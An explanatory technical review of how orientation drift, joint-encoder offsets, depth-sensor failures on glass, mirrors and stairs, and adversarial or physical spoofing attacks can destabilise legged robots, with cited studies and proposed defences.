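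Controllers without neural networks can also have this weakness. With the same limits on orientation errors and commands, a learned adversary toppled a simulated Unitree A1 quadruped that used model predictive control. This method repeatedly calculates the best forces for the next few moments from a physical model of the robot. The failure suggests that part of the problem is that any balancing controller depends on accurate orientation data.

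Ordinary testing by hand may not reveal such weaknesses. Shi and colleagues asked 100 volunteers with a background in robotics to use joysticks to topple a simulated robot running their blind policy. Each volunteer had five minutes and could push the body with up to 100 N and change the sideways and turning commands. Only three succeeded, and their attacks took between 4.0 and 11.5 seconds on average. A learned adversary, slowed to five changes a second to make the contest fairer, needed 1.4 seconds. A similar policy trained with random forces of up to 100 N withstood stronger attacks than one trained without them, but a learned adversary with the same 100 N limit still made the robot fall.

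The following year, Zhang, Duan and colleagues simulated an adversary that could alter all 34 inputs of an ANYmal policy, including the measured angle and speed of every joint. They ran ten episodes of up to four seconds on each of three terrains and counted the falls.

| Terrain | No attack | Random noise | Fast gradient sign | Projected gradient descent | Zhang, Duan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
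| Flat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Hill | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Obstacles | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Over the three terrains, their attack caused 10 falls in 30 episodes, projected gradient descent caused six, and random noise caused one. Chance would rarely produce a difference as large as the one between the attack and random noise, but with so few episodes it could easily explain the difference between the attack and projected gradient descent.

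We can't infer from these falls how large a joint error must be to make a robot fall. The same budget, 0.125, applies to inputs as different as body height, joint angle and joint speed. If it is in radians, it would allow an error of 7° in each joint, but if the inputs were rescaled, the allowed error could be different. The adversary also altered the orientation and joint readings together, so either could have caused a given fall. The robot was also running at 3.7 m/s, which leaves little time to recover. For humanoids, *Keep on Going* (2025) describes an adversary that alters both sensor readings and actions, but only when the robot is most vulnerable.

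### Where orientation errors come from

A gyroscope measures how fast the body rotates, and the state estimator adds up these measurements to track the body's lean. If the gyroscope has a small persistent error, called a bias, the error in the estimated lean grows with time. A bias of 0.01 rad/s would produce a false lean of 3° in about five seconds if nothing corrected it.

The correction comes partly from the accelerometer, which senses the direction of gravity. But it also senses the robot's own acceleration and can't separate the two. When a level robot accelerates sideways at 0.5 m/s², the accelerometer gives the same reading as it would at a 3° lean. Estimators therefore rely on the gyroscope over short periods and the accelerometer over longer ones.

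In *Four Simple Proprioceptive Estimators for Legged Robots*, Dellaert, Noh and colleagues (2026) attribute the drift to noise in consumer-grade inertial sensors and use the feet's contact with the ground to reduce it. In *LAG-IO*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) measure the gyroscope biases and the starting roll and pitch while the robot stands still. The biases change afterwards, so the estimator keeps recalculating them as the robot walks.

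Foot contacts help the estimator only while the feet do not slip. In *Attention-Based Neural-Augmented Kalman Filter for Legged Robot State Estimation*, Lee and Kim (2026) gave each foot on the ground a slip score from 0 to 1 based on its speed. The score had a correlation of 0.68 with the estimator's total error in position, velocity and rotation. Slip would then account for about 46 per cent of the variation in the error, and they attribute the rest to terrain shape, sensor noise and model errors. Slip's true share may be smaller, because they calculate foot speed from the estimated motion of the body, and an error in that estimate can raise the score even when the foot is not slipping.

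Many estimators try to detect slips and react to them. The one in *MUSE* (2025) compares each foot's measured speed and position with the intended ones, and gives the leg data less weight if both differ by too much. This keeps a bad contact from spoiling the estimate, but it also leaves less data for correcting the inertial sensor when the robot may already be losing its footing.

The third source of error is the estimator's model of the legs, and it remains even with a firm foothold. In *Contact-Constrained Lower-Limb Joint-Offset Calibration for Humanoid Robots*, Lu, Lan and colleagues (2026) added a constant error to the pitch angle of both hips in recordings of a walking humanoid. The robot's calculated height drifted by 1.04 metres for every degree of error. This drift is in position rather than lean, but it shows how quickly a small fault in the leg model accumulates over many steps.

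*DogLegs* (2025) reports outdoor rotation errors of 1.8° to 2.3° for ordinary leg-based estimation on asphalt, in car parks, on a construction site and off road, and 1.5° to 2.1° with additional inertial sensors on the legs. These figures include heading errors, which neither gravity nor foot measurements can correct, so the lean errors are probably smaller. A lean error of 3° is therefore plausible as a peak, and perhaps for longer on bad ground, but it isn't normal for a working estimator.

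### When a joint's zero is wrong

Shi and colleagues left joint readings out of their attack because modern encoders are very accurate. But an encoder that measures movement almost perfectly can still give the wrong angle, because someone has to set its zero position. If that zero is off by 1°, so is every later reading. Lu and colleagues point out that offsets of less than a degree can misplace a humanoid's foot by centimetres. On an 80 cm leg, a 0.7° error at the hip moves the foot by about 1 cm.

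The method finds the offsets without outside equipment. The robot keeps both feet fixed and moves through squats and lunges while a computer uses the measured joint angles to calculate the position of one foot relative to the other. The true position doesn't change, so if the calculated one does, the joint angles must be wrong. The computer searches for the offsets that keep the calculated position most nearly constant. Some errors are hard to separate. The hip, knee and ankle all bend the leg forwards and backwards, and the direction of the foot depends only on the sum of their angles, so a knee offset of +1° and an ankle offset of −1° leave the foot's direction unchanged.

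On two humanoid models made by AGIBOT, the method gave offsets of up to 1.4° on one and 1.0° on the other before the experimenters introduced any errors of their own. These figures are rough because Lu and colleagues could not check them against the true mechanical zeros, and the estimates for one hip joint had a standard deviation of about 1° across three sessions.

They also tested in simulation how offsets affect a walking policy. With offsets of 3°, the humanoid typically strayed 1.2 metres from its proper path. After calibration, the deviation fell to 2.7 cm. The robot stayed upright in all 35 trials, with and without the correction. So a constant joint error of 3° can send a robot well off course without making it fall, much as the rod in the earlier example leaned but stayed up. Lu and colleagues did not try large offsets on the physical robot because they might have caused a fall.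 They also did not search for changing joint errors, which would be the harder test.

A wrong zero gives the policy false joint angles and also makes the robot carry out commands incorrectly. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026), a study of robots that handle objects, points out that when a policy outputs an absolute joint angle, a robot with a wrong zero moves the joint to the wrong place. Legged robots have the same problem because their PD controllers compare the target with the faulty measurement. With the k_p of 25 that Wang and colleagues use on the Go2, a 3° offset produces 1.3 newton-metres of unwanted torque in a joint that is already at its target.

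*Hidden Variables* keeps the offset from affecting the command by having the policy output a change in joint angle instead of an absolute angle. Walking policies commonly add the network's output to a fixed default posture, which makes the target absolute, so an offset still affects their commands.

A frozen encoder should be more dangerous than one with the wrong zero position. If the angle reading stops changing, the PD controller applies the same torque wherever the joint goes, and the joint can swing until it hits something. If the measured speed also freezes at zero, the controller no longer damps the motion. Yet according to *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (2026), research on joint faults mostly addresses joints that lock and motors that lose power, neither of which makes the sensor report a false angle.

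### Which readings can a robot do without?

Yu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Important Sensory Feedback for Learning Locomotion Skills*, ranked the inputs of policies for a simulated A1 quadruped. They started with nine kinds of reading, 64 numbers in all, and scored each number by its contribution to the policy's output:

score = size of the input × average slope of the output, as the input goes from zero to its actual value

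Joint positions, the gravity vector, and the body's linear and angular velocity together received about 80 per cent of the total score. Joint speeds, torques, foot positions, foot contacts and the body's position shared the rest. The ranking changed from moment to moment. The gravity vector mattered most while a fallen robot was rolling over, and joint positions mattered most once it was getting to its feet.

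Yu and colleagues then trained new policies on only some of the readings. Policies given only the four important kinds scored at least 93.7 per cent as high as policies given all nine. With only the other five, a trotting robot reached 11.7 per cent of the usual forward speed, and a bounding robot reached 5.9 per cent.

We can't read these scores as a list of the most dangerous errors, because the formula multiplies by the size of the input. When a robot stands level, the horizontal parts of the gravity vector are almost zero, so they score almost nothing even if the gradient is large. A sensor error that makes the robot appear to lean changes those parts, so an input that contributes little in normal walking can still do great harm when it is wrong.

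Bhatt, Kaidanov and colleagues (2026) show in *Blind Dexterity* that a policy can do without even the inertial sensor if it learns without it. They trained a Unitree G1 humanoid in simulation to walk and withstand pushes with different sets of sensor readings, and averaged the results over five training runs.

| Readings besides joint positions and speeds | Survival | Error in walking speed |
|---|---|---|
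| Inertial sensor and previous joint targets | 96.1% | 0.34 m/s |
| Previous joint targets | 90.4% | 0.39 m/s |
| None | 89.1% | 0.44 m/s |

All three policies also walked on the real robot. The one with joint readings and previous targets kept its balance and recovered from pushes, though less reliably than the one with the inertial sensor. It can balance without that sensor because the gap between a joint's target angle and its measured angle shows how hard the joint is pushing, and the pattern of forces in the legs depends on how the body leans. The policy without previous targets can't calculate that gap, and it failed to recover from one large push in simulation that the other two recovered from.

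Direct measurements of the ground can help in a similar way. In *Ground contact and reaction force sensing for linear policy control* (2025), which used simpler linear controllers, quadrupeds walked further and survived longer with foot-contact or force readings and an inertial sensor than with the inertial sensor alone.

So a robot's joint readings contain much of the information it would need to notice a false lean, but an ordinary policy may not use them for that. Bhatt and colleagues removed the inertial sensor before training, which forced the policy to find a substitute. A policy trained with a good inertial sensor has little need to learn such a substitute, and we can't infer from the survival rates above what it would do if that sensor failed or began to give false readings in the middle of a step.

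## Why do glass, shiny floors and stairs mislead depth sensing?

Errors in a robot's sense of its own body are usually small, but a depth sensor can misplace the floor by a metre. The sensor calculates distance from light, and the result is correct only if the light travelled straight between the sensor and the nearest surface. Glass, mirrors and polished floors send light along other paths. Dark, blank or sunlit surfaces give the sensor too little usable signal, and the edge of a landing blocks its view of the stairs below. These errors reach the policy through the height map, and the mapping software adds more.

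### How depth sensors measure distance

A stereo camera consists of two cameras side by side. Software finds the same spot in both images and measures how far it shifts from one to the other. Near objects shift more than distant ones:

distance = focal length × gap between the cameras / shift

If the focal length is 420 pixels and the two lenses are 5 cm apart, a spot 1 m away shifts by 21 pixels and a spot 3 m away shifts by 7. If the software measures each shift as one pixel too small, it places the near spot 5 cm too far away and the distant one 50 cm too far. Real cameras measure shifts to a fraction of a pixel, but their errors grow with distance in the same way. *Reliability-Guided RGB-D Sensor Fusion for Glare-Resilient Navigation Costmaps* (Tsai, 2026) uses a noise formula for the Intel RealSense D435 stereo camera that gives about 6 mm at 1 m, 4 cm at 3 m and 10 cm at 5 m. In *Empirical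 Comparison of Four Stereoscopic Depth Sensing Cameras for Robotics Applications* (2025), errors generally stayed under 2 cm up to 1.75 m, then rose steeply for three of the four cameras.

The software can only match a spot that looks different from its neighbours, so it may find nothing to match on a white wall or fresh snow. The D435 therefore projects an infrared pattern onto the scene to add texture. The pattern stops helping when sunlight washes it out or a shiny surface distorts it.

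A time-of-flight camera lights up the whole scene and measures how long the light takes to return to each pixel. LiDAR uses the same principle with narrow laser beams. Neither needs surface texture, but both need enough of their own light to come back. Miki and colleagues note that time-of-flight cameras often fail on dark surfaces and become noisy in sunlight. On a shiny floor, a single pixel may also receive light by two routes, directly and after an extra bounce. The camera may then report a blend of the two distances, which places a point where there is no surface.

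### Glass and mirrors

When a laser beam hits a window, some of the light bounces off and some passes through. Li, Zhao and Schwertfeger (2024) explain in *Detection and Utilization of Reflections in LiDAR Scans Through Plane Optimization* that the LiDAR may report the glass, an object behind it, or an object on the robot's side that the glass reflects. The glass sends back a strong signal only when the beam hits it almost head-on, and the signal quickly becomes too weak to detect as the beam moves away from that angle.

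In one example from Li and colleagues, a single beam produces three echoes. The first comes from the glass, the second and strongest from a reflected object, and the last from something beyond the glass. A LiDAR that keeps only the strongest and last echoes would record both objects but miss the glass. Li and colleagues also used 187 scans to map a place with windows and a mirror. Of the 6.3 million points in the map, about 700,000, or 11 per cent, were reflections. They chose the place for its reflective surfaces, so the share in an ordinary building is probably lower.

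According to *GRAR* (2026), which deals with laser scanners used for surveying, glass often produces sparse, broken or missing readings, and software that can't locate the glass can't tell which points are reflections. This makes the reflections harder to remove. Transparent obstacles near the ground can also mislead sensors. When Miki and colleagues put a block of clear acrylic in front of ANYmal, the sensors did not measure it accurately, and the robot walked up to it as if the ground were flat.

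A mirror produces an error that we can calculate exactly. Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues (2026), in *MirrorGuard*, a study of mirrors beside roads, give the distance that a LiDAR measures:

measured distance = distance to the mirror + distance from the mirror to the object

When a LiDAR beam bounces off a mirror-like surface and then hits an object, the sensor measures the length of the whole path. It cannot detect the change in direction, so it places the object at that distance along the beam's original direction. This is where a person would see the object's mirror image. If the surface is a floor, an object at height *h* above it appears at depth *h* below it.

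For example, if a camera is 0.5 m above a mirror-like floor and points down at 30°, its line of sight meets the floor after 1 m. It then reflects upwards at 30° and travels another 2 m to the underside of a shelf 1 m above the floor, so the camera reports 3 m instead of 1 m. A point 3 m along the original line is 1.5 m below the camera, so the map shows a pit 1 m deep, directly under the shelf and 2.6 m ahead of the camera. If the reflected line met a ceiling 2.5 m above the floor instead, the pit would be 2.5 m deep. A stereo camera makes the same error because the mirror image appears in both of its views. *Indoor Obstacle Discovery on Reflective Ground via Monocular Camera* (2024) calls these images "unreal objects" and says they easily disrupt stereo reconstruction.

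Most floors reflect much less light than a mirror. LiDAR light bounces off a mirror on the way out and again on the way back, so Bouferroum and colleagues multiply the signal strength by the square of the mirror's reflectance. A mirror that reflects 90 per cent of the light returns 81 per cent of the signal. Glass reflects only about 9 per cent of light that arrives at 30° to the surface, and polished stone reflects roughly the same, which leaves less than 1 per cent after two bounces. At 10°, glass reflects about 39 per cent, which leaves 15 per cent. A beam from a sensor half a metre above the floor arrives at this angle almost 3 m ahead. A polished floor is therefore more likely to produce false pits at a distance than close to the robot's feet.

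### Missing data and wrong data

On most difficult surfaces, a depth sensor can either return no reading, which leaves a hole in the depth image, or return a wrong distance.

| Surface or condition | Missing data | Wrong data |
|---|---|---|
| Blank wall or floor | Stereo software finds no match | Stereo software matches the wrong spot |
| Dark surface | Too little light returns | Weak signals give noisy distances |
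| Sunlight | It drowns the projected pattern | Time-of-flight distances become noisy |
| Glass | Light passes through and doesn't return | The sensor reports a reflection or an object behind the glass |
| Mirror, polished or wet floor | Light bounces away from the sensor | A mirror image appears as a pit |
| Snow | Stereo software finds no match | The sensor reports the top of the snow, but the foot sinks |

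Software can recognize missing depth readings, but a wrong distance often looks like any other reading. Bouferroum and colleagues stress that a reflected LiDAR point is a real measurement of the sensor's own pulse. The sensor is working correctly, so a check for hardware faults would not detect the error.

Missing data are also much easier to count. In *Bootstrap Perception Under Hardware Depth Failure for Indoor Robot Navigation*, Pushparaju, Mattam and Arab (2026) drove a robot with a time-of-flight camera for nearly seven minutes along a university corridor with polished floors and glass walls. On average, 45 per cent of the pixels had no valid distance, rising to 78 per cent in the worst stretch. These figures probably overstate the effect of glass and polish, because the team also counted every distance beyond 5 m as invalid, and a camera pointed down a corridor captures many distant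 surfaces. They also don't measure how many of the remaining pixels were wrong.

Tsai tested a wheeled robot that used a D435 to cross polished corridors and pass glass walls and glossy tiles. With ordinary mapping software, it had 14 collisions in 98 runs under severe glare. Tsai then added a small neural network that estimates how reliable each pixel is, so that the software could ignore unreliable pixels and treat the affected places as neither blocked nor free. This version had one collision in 105 runs. It also slowed the robot from 0.5 to 0.15 m/s when more than 40 per cent of the pixels seemed unreliable, which may explain part of the improvement. A legged robot in mid-stride can't always wait for a better view, because it has to put its raised foot down somewhere.

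Software can also turn missing data into wrong data. Pushparaju and colleagues filled the holes with distances that a neural network estimated from the colour image. This usefully added obstacles that the other sensors had missed, but in the worst stretch it also marked 5.2 per cent of the original map's free space as blocked. The team attributed about half of this to false surfaces that the network had generated in empty space. *Reliability-Guided Depth Fusion for Glare-Resilient Navigation Costmaps* (2026) argues that for navigation, a false surface can be more dangerous than a reading marked as unreliable.

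### How errors get into the height map and stay there

Miki, Wellhausen and colleagues (2022), in *Elevation Mapping for Locomotion and Navigation using GPU*, describe how the software behind ANYmal's height map combines many scans. For each square, or cell, of the grid, it stores a height *h* and an uncertainty. When a new reading *p* arrives, the software takes a weighted average:

new height = (σ_p² h + σ_m² p) / (σ_p² + σ_m²)

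σ_m is the uncertainty of the stored height and σ_p that of the new reading, which grows in proportion to the distance from the sensor. If the stored height is 0 cm with an uncertainty of 1 cm, and the new reading is 5 cm with an uncertainty of 2 cm, the new height is 1 cm.

Combining repeated readings reduces random noise because errors in different directions cancel, but it can't remove an error that is the same in every scan. Suppose each reading of a shiny patch has an uncertainty of 2 cm and the readings are also 5 cm too low on average. After 25 readings, which take 1.25 seconds at 20 updates a second, the calculated uncertainty is only 0.4 cm, but the estimated height is still about 5 cm too low.

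The software filters out outliers by rejecting any reading that differs too much from the cell's stored height. But it accepts the first reading of a new cell because it has no stored height to compare it with. If a robot first measures a polished floor from 3 m away and records a false pit, the software may reject the correct readings when the robot comes closer. Each rejection increases the cell's uncertainty, so the software eventually accepts the correct readings.

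Old data cause a similar problem when something in the scene moves. If a person walks away, the map cells where they stood may still show an obstacle. To remove it, the software traces a straight line from the sensor to each new point. If the line passes below a cell's stored height, the software deletes that height because the obstacle can't still be there. This rule clears false obstacles but not false pits, because no line to the real floor passes below a false pit's stored height.

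A mirror can even make the rule delete correct data. In the earlier illustration, the line from the camera to the false point enters the floor 0.87 m ahead of the camera and is 65 cm below the floor at 2 m. Under the rule, no floor can exist above that line, so the software may delete real floor between the robot and the false pit, although it first checks the line's angle and how recently other readings updated the cell.

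Overhangs cause errors even when the sensor measures every distance correctly. The map stores only one height per cell, so it can't represent both a branch and the ground beneath it. On ANYmal's mountain hike, vegetation above the robot caused severe errors in the map. Software by Miki, Wellhausen and colleagues ignores points above a sloping line that starts near the robot. In their test, it removed an overhanging obstacle that older software showed as a wall. The line has to be low enough to exclude branches but high enough to keep steep ground.

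### Steps that the camera can't see

Going downstairs is difficult even with a perfect sensor. For example, a camera 0.5 m above a landing and 1 m back from its edge can't see any of the first step down if each step is 17 cm high and 29 cm deep, as on Miki and colleagues' obstacle course. The camera's line of sight just over the edge drops 0.5 m for every metre forward, so it reaches the level of the first step 34 cm beyond the edge, which is past the end of that step.

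When the camera is more than about 85 cm from the top edge of a staircase, it can't see the lower steps because the stairs descend more steeply than its line of sight. Even at 50 cm, it misses the first 17 cm of the first step down. Going up, it can see the tops of only the first two steps, because the third is 51 cm high, just above the camera.

The map's heights in the unseen area depend on how the software fills gaps. Miki, Wellhausen and colleagues offer a filter that fills each gap with the lowest height along its border. Suppose the stairs lead down to another floor 51 cm below the landing. From 1 m back, the camera can see only the part of that floor at least 1.02 m beyond the edge. The filter gives the whole gap the height of the lower floor, so the map shows a single drop of 51 cm instead of three steps of 17 cm. If the staircase is longer and the camera can't see the bottom, the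 landing is the gap's only known border, so the filter extends the landing as flat ground over the stairs.

Miki and colleagues acknowledge this danger for their own policy. At a cliff or a stepping stone, the policy acts as if the ground continues, so the robot may step off and fall. However, if the camera can see past the edge without seeing any ground, the ground must be below the line of sight. The mapping software can store this line as an upper limit on the ground's height in each unseen cell. At the far end of the first step in our example, the ground must be at least 14.5 cm below the landing, close to the true 17 cm. A steep fall in this limit can indicate a drop.

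The ground under the robot's body is also hard to see. A forward-facing camera sees a patch of ground before the feet reach it, so the policy must rely on older images when the robot steps there. Song and colleagues say humanoid policies of this kind lose track of the ground beneath them when the robot slows down, stops or turns. Their own robot uses a network to fill in the ground behind its legs. The network would tend to smooth over sharp edges if it learned only to predict heights, so they also trained it to mark the edges of steps and curbs.

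Boston Dynamics' support page *How Spot Avoids Obstacles* describes gaps between the views of the five depth cameras on Spot, its commercial four-legged robot. The front gaps end about 2 m from the robot, while the rear gaps extend beyond the cameras' range. Spot keeps obstacles in memory when they pass into a gap, but it may miss one that moves or that stays in a gap throughout the robot's approach.

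### Soft ground and slipping feet

A depth sensor measures where a surface is but not whether it can bear weight, so tall grass and deep snow look like solid ground. Miki and colleagues tested this with a foam block that appeared solid in ANYmal's sensor data. The robot prepared to step onto the block, but the foam gave way under its foot.

Foot slips can also distort the map, because they add error to the position estimate that the software uses to combine scans. If the estimated body height drifts by 5 cm, the next scan puts level ground 5 cm too high or too low. The map then shows a false 5 cm step where the new scan meets the old map.

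Miki, Wellhausen and colleagues reduce this error by comparing each scan with the flat parts of the map and moving the whole map up or down to match. *Perceptive Mixed-Integer Footstep Control for Underactuated Bipedal Walking on Rough Terrain* (2025) uses the grounded foot of Cassie, a two-legged robot, as a reference. Before each update, the software moves the map so that the map's height under that foot matches the foot's position.

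Neither method corrects sideways or forward drift, which is harmless on flat ground but shifts the estimated position of every edge on stairs. With steps 29 cm deep and 17 cm high, a forward error of 5 cm makes the estimated height wrong by 17 cm across about a sixth of the staircase. A foot that lands near an edge could then meet the ground much earlier or later than the estimated height implies.

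We have few measurements of how wrong these maps are on a moving robot. *Robust Reinforcement Learning-Based Locomotion for Resource-Constrained Quadrupeds with Exteroceptive Sensing* (2025) compared a quadruped's map with a precise 3D scan as the robot crossed a wooden obstacle with steps and a ramp. With one type of sensor, an extra camera at the rear reduced the average error by 13 per cent. The extra camera helped more when the robot's estimate of its own motion was worse, presumably because newer readings could replace badly placed old ones. However, the errors that matter most may barely change the average, since a misplaced edge affects only a few points.

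In Miki and colleagues' field tests, both stereo cameras and LiDAR led to bad maps. The stereo camera maps showed the trench in place of the metal floor, much as in the mirror illustration, and were empty on snow. The LiDAR maps had errors from overhanging branches, soft vegetation, slipping feet and ground hidden behind slopes. Several of these problems can occur together. On snowy stairs, for example, the cameras may detect nothing or only the top of the snow, while the slippery surface makes the position estimate drift.

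### Hazards with no height

Some hazards are missing from the height map because they have almost no height. *What the Elevation Map Cannot See* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a Unitree G1 humanoid on floors with boxes, a fallen bottle, a phone and spilled water. In the map, the 7.1 cm high bottle was hard to tell from noise, and the 1.4 cm thick phone did not show up. By Tsai's formula, the noise of a D435 at 2 m is about 1.8 cm, more than the phone's thickness. A better sensor might detect the phone but not the water, which has no detectable height.

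Yao and colleagues compared two policies that learned from the same teacher. One used only depth images and the robot's joint and body readings, and the other also used colour images. Each policy walked five times on each of three floor surfaces, and the table combines each policy's 15 trials.

| Hazard | Trials with contact, depth only | Trials with contact, depth and colour |
|---|---|---|
| Visible in the map (such as a box) | 2 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
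| Hard to see in the map (bottle) | 9 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
| Invisible in the map (phone or spill) | 15 of 15 | 2 of 15 |

The robot with only depth images touched a phone or a spill in all 15 trials, compared with two for the robot with colour. Fifteen trials are too few for precise rates, but the difference is too large to be due to chance. Colour also helped in simulation, where it cut contact with phones and spills on uneven ground from 21 to 6 per cent of runs. The depth-only policy's rate was lower in simulation than in the physical trials partly because each simulated run ended at the first contact, so a robot that hit a bottle never reached the phone.

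These figures are counts of contacts, not falls. The simulation did not make spills slippery, so stepping in one did not affect the robot's balance. On a real floor, a puddle can reflect like a mirror and create a false pit in the map. It can then make a foot slip, which can add error to the position estimate that the map depends on.

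## Could someone cause sensor errors from outside the robot?

Researchers have crashed a drone with sound, made a car brake for a false obstacle created with a mirror, and shifted vehicles' estimated positions by metres with laser light. No published experiment appears to have made a legged robot fall in any of these ways. Sabouri (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots*, surveyed 130 publications and graded only 15 as direct tests on quadrupeds. The examples it highlights involve remote control over a delayed link, software flaws, and a language model that accepted harmful instructions, not disturbed sensors. We therefore have to judge the risk to a walking robot from results on other machines. That risk depends on what the attacker can reach.

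### What an attacker can reach

The adversary in Zhang and colleagues' formal model knows the robot's true state and can choose any permitted false state at every step. In practice, an attacker would need access to the robot's software or to the data bus that carries its sensor messages. Such access is possible on some commercial robots. Sabouri describes a flaw, disclosed in 2025, in a quadruped that US and allied forces use for patrols. The robot's control channel reportedly had no authentication, so someone on the same network could pose as the operator. But an intruder who can rewrite sensor messages can often send joint commands too, and so can make the robot fall without relying on a subtle 3° sensor error. Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025), in *SoK: Cybersecurity Assessment of Humanoid Ecosystem*, knew of no major publicly documented cyberattack on a humanoid.

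Research on sensor spoofing, the deliberate faking of sensor signals, usually assumes an attacker without software access. Xu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *SoK: Rethinking Sensor Spoofing Attacks against Robotic Vehicles*, reviewed 71 papers on cars, drones and automated guided vehicles whose attackers can only interfere with the sensors or change the surroundings. The review leaves out robots in which a single learned model turns sensor data into commands, as walking policies roughly do, because such robots were mostly academic in 2022.

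An error in a physical sensor spreads to every value the robot computes from it. A disturbed gyroscope could corrupt nine of the blind ANYmal policy's 48 inputs (the gravity direction and the linear and angular velocity). In the perceptive policy, it could also corrupt the 208 height samples through the estimated pose. A disturbed encoder would corrupt the measured angle and speed of one joint, and any velocity estimate relying on that leg. An attacker can't set these values individually and has to guess the robot's state by watching it.

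Someone who only arranges the surroundings has even less control. A mirror or clear panel changes the depth readings but not the joint or inertial readings, until the robot bumps into something or steps in the wrong place. In the formal model, the mirror is a fixed rule that assigns a false set of ground heights to each true position of the robot. The attacker has to choose that rule before the robot arrives.

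| Attacker's access | Inputs the attacker can falsify | Control over timing |
|---|---|---|
| Software or data bus | Any of them, independently | Every control step |
| One physical sensor | Those computed from that sensor | Partial |
| Surroundings only | Height samples or depth images | None once the scene is set |

The attack that unbalanced the real ANYmal combined false orientation readings with altered velocity commands. It needed software access because sound or light aimed at a sensor would not change the commands. The false readings alone were not enough to unbalance the robot.

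### Sound, light and magnets

A micro-mechanical gyroscope contains a tiny mass that the chip keeps vibrating. When the device turns, the mass also swings sideways, and the chip measures this motion to detect rotation. An accelerometer measures how far a similar mass shifts on its springs. Sound can also shake these masses. If its frequency matches a mass's natural frequency, a large vibration builds up, and the chip registers rotation or acceleration that never happened. The same kind of resonance let a small sine wave topple the rod in the earlier example.

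In *Injected and Delivered*, Tu, Lin and colleagues (2018) tested the effect of sound on 25 devices with inertial sensors, including phones, virtual-reality headsets and self-balancing transporters. Sound affected 23 of the devices, and the researchers could partly control the response of 17. They made the motor run on the transporters, the tested devices most like a walking robot. They also cite an earlier experiment that crashed a drone by disturbing its gyroscope.

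The false signal oscillates, and tiny drifts in the chip's sampling clock change its frequency, so an attacker has trouble producing a steady false reading. A false rotation that keeps reversing mostly cancels out when the state estimator adds it up into a lean angle, but the policy still receives it directly as angular velocity.

LiDAR and time-of-flight cameras can register similar light from another source as their own. If that light arrives at the right moment, the sensor may record a point where there is nothing. A sensor that keeps only one echo per pulse may then lose the real surface as well. In stereo cameras, a bright light can appear in different places in the two images and make the software match the wrong spots. Sabouri cites experiments on vehicle LiDAR in which false points had the intended effect 75 per cent of the time. Another attack removed 90 per cent of an obstacle's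 points, with a success rate of 92.7 per cent.

False points can also mislead a vehicle about its own position, because localization software calculates motion by matching successive LiDAR scans. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports position errors of more than 4.2 metres on real ground vehicles with three popular algorithms. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack for places with many distinctive surfaces, where older attacks had often failed. In simulation, it caused an error of at least 3 metres in 87.2 per cent of trials, compared with 22.8 per cent for an older method. It also succeeded almost every time on real LiDAR data from an indoor test, but that data came from a sensor rig, so no robot was steering by the false position.

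An attacker can cause similar errors with a mirror, without a light source. Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, used mirrors to create false obstacles in a test vehicle's LiDAR data, which made its driving software brake. They also used a mirror to hide a traffic cone by deflecting the LiDAR's beams.

There is less evidence about attacks with magnets. Many joint encoders measure the field of a small magnet that turns with the joint, and any outside magnetic field adds to it. *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors* (2016) recounts attacks that affected a vehicle's stability by targeting its magnetic wheel-speed sensors. *PhantomTac* (2026) describes magnetic tags that disturb the touch sensors of robot arms and humanoids, but neither ANYmal policy uses touch sensors. Distance also protects a robot's joints,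 because doubling the distance to a small magnet cuts its field to about an eighth.

### From drones and cars to legs

A drone relies heavily on its gyroscope to stay level, while a walking robot can also use its legs. If three feet stay planted, the robot can calculate how its body is turning from the changes in its joint angles. But a trotting quadruped usually has only two diagonally opposite feet on the ground. It can then measure every rotation from its joint angles except the one around the line between those feet, which is also the way it tips most easily. It can measure that rotation once the next feet land, but it may already be falling by then.

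The controller must also use the evidence from the legs. A policy trained with a good gyroscope may keep relying on it even when its readings conflict with those from the legs, unlike Bhatt and colleagues' humanoid, which learned to walk without an inertial sensor.

The vehicle results on false obstacles apply more to a robot's choice of route than to its balance. The perceptive ANYmal policy uses ground heights only within 48 cm of each foot. A false wall several metres away could make the navigation software stop the robot or send it another way. The wall would affect the walking policy only if the false points were still in the height map when the robot reached them. A false position is more dangerous on stairs, for the same reason that natural drift is.

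Sabouri expects LiDAR spoofing to work less well on a quadruped because its gait keeps moving the sensor, but to have worse consequences when it works, because a robot halfway up a staircase can't simply brake. Both judgements are reasonable, but neither is based on a test. The survey also rates quadrupeds as likely to lose stability within 50 milliseconds of sensor corruption, which is too pessimistic as a general rule. In Shi and colleagues' attack, the orientation error took at least 200 milliseconds to reach its full size, and ANYmal has walked across snow with an empty height map.

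### Shielding and cross-checks

Sound-absorbing material can protect an inertial sensor, and a steel housing can weaken an outside magnetic field before it reaches an encoder. A depth sensor is harder to shield because it must let light in. Some newer LiDARs therefore vary the timing of their pulses and give them a recognizable pattern. Bouferroum and colleagues consider injecting false points into these LiDARs impractical, but Sabouri cites a test in which an attack still hid five real vehicles from them.

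*Attack Resilience and Recovery* describes a check in which the sensor stops sending out its signal at unpredictable moments. Anything it still receives then must come from another source. This check can't detect a mirror, because a mirror reflects the sensor's own light, which stops when the signal does.

Bouferroum and colleagues' filter, MirrorGuard, detects mirrors by their geometry instead. It looks for large flat surfaces with LiDAR points apparently behind them. If the surface is opaque, no beam can have travelled straight to those points. The filter also checks whether the points are unusually dim, as they would be if the light had bounced off a mirror twice. On nine recordings of real mirror attacks, it removed 96.31 per cent of the false vehicle's points and kept 99.99 per cent of the others.

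MirrorGuard would need changes to work on a walking robot. It discards the ground before it looks for mirrors, so it would probably miss a reflective floor. It also doesn't try to detect hidden objects. Each scan takes 59 milliseconds to process, about three control steps of a walking policy, and the filter needs several scans to confirm suspicious points. A robot might put its foot down before then.

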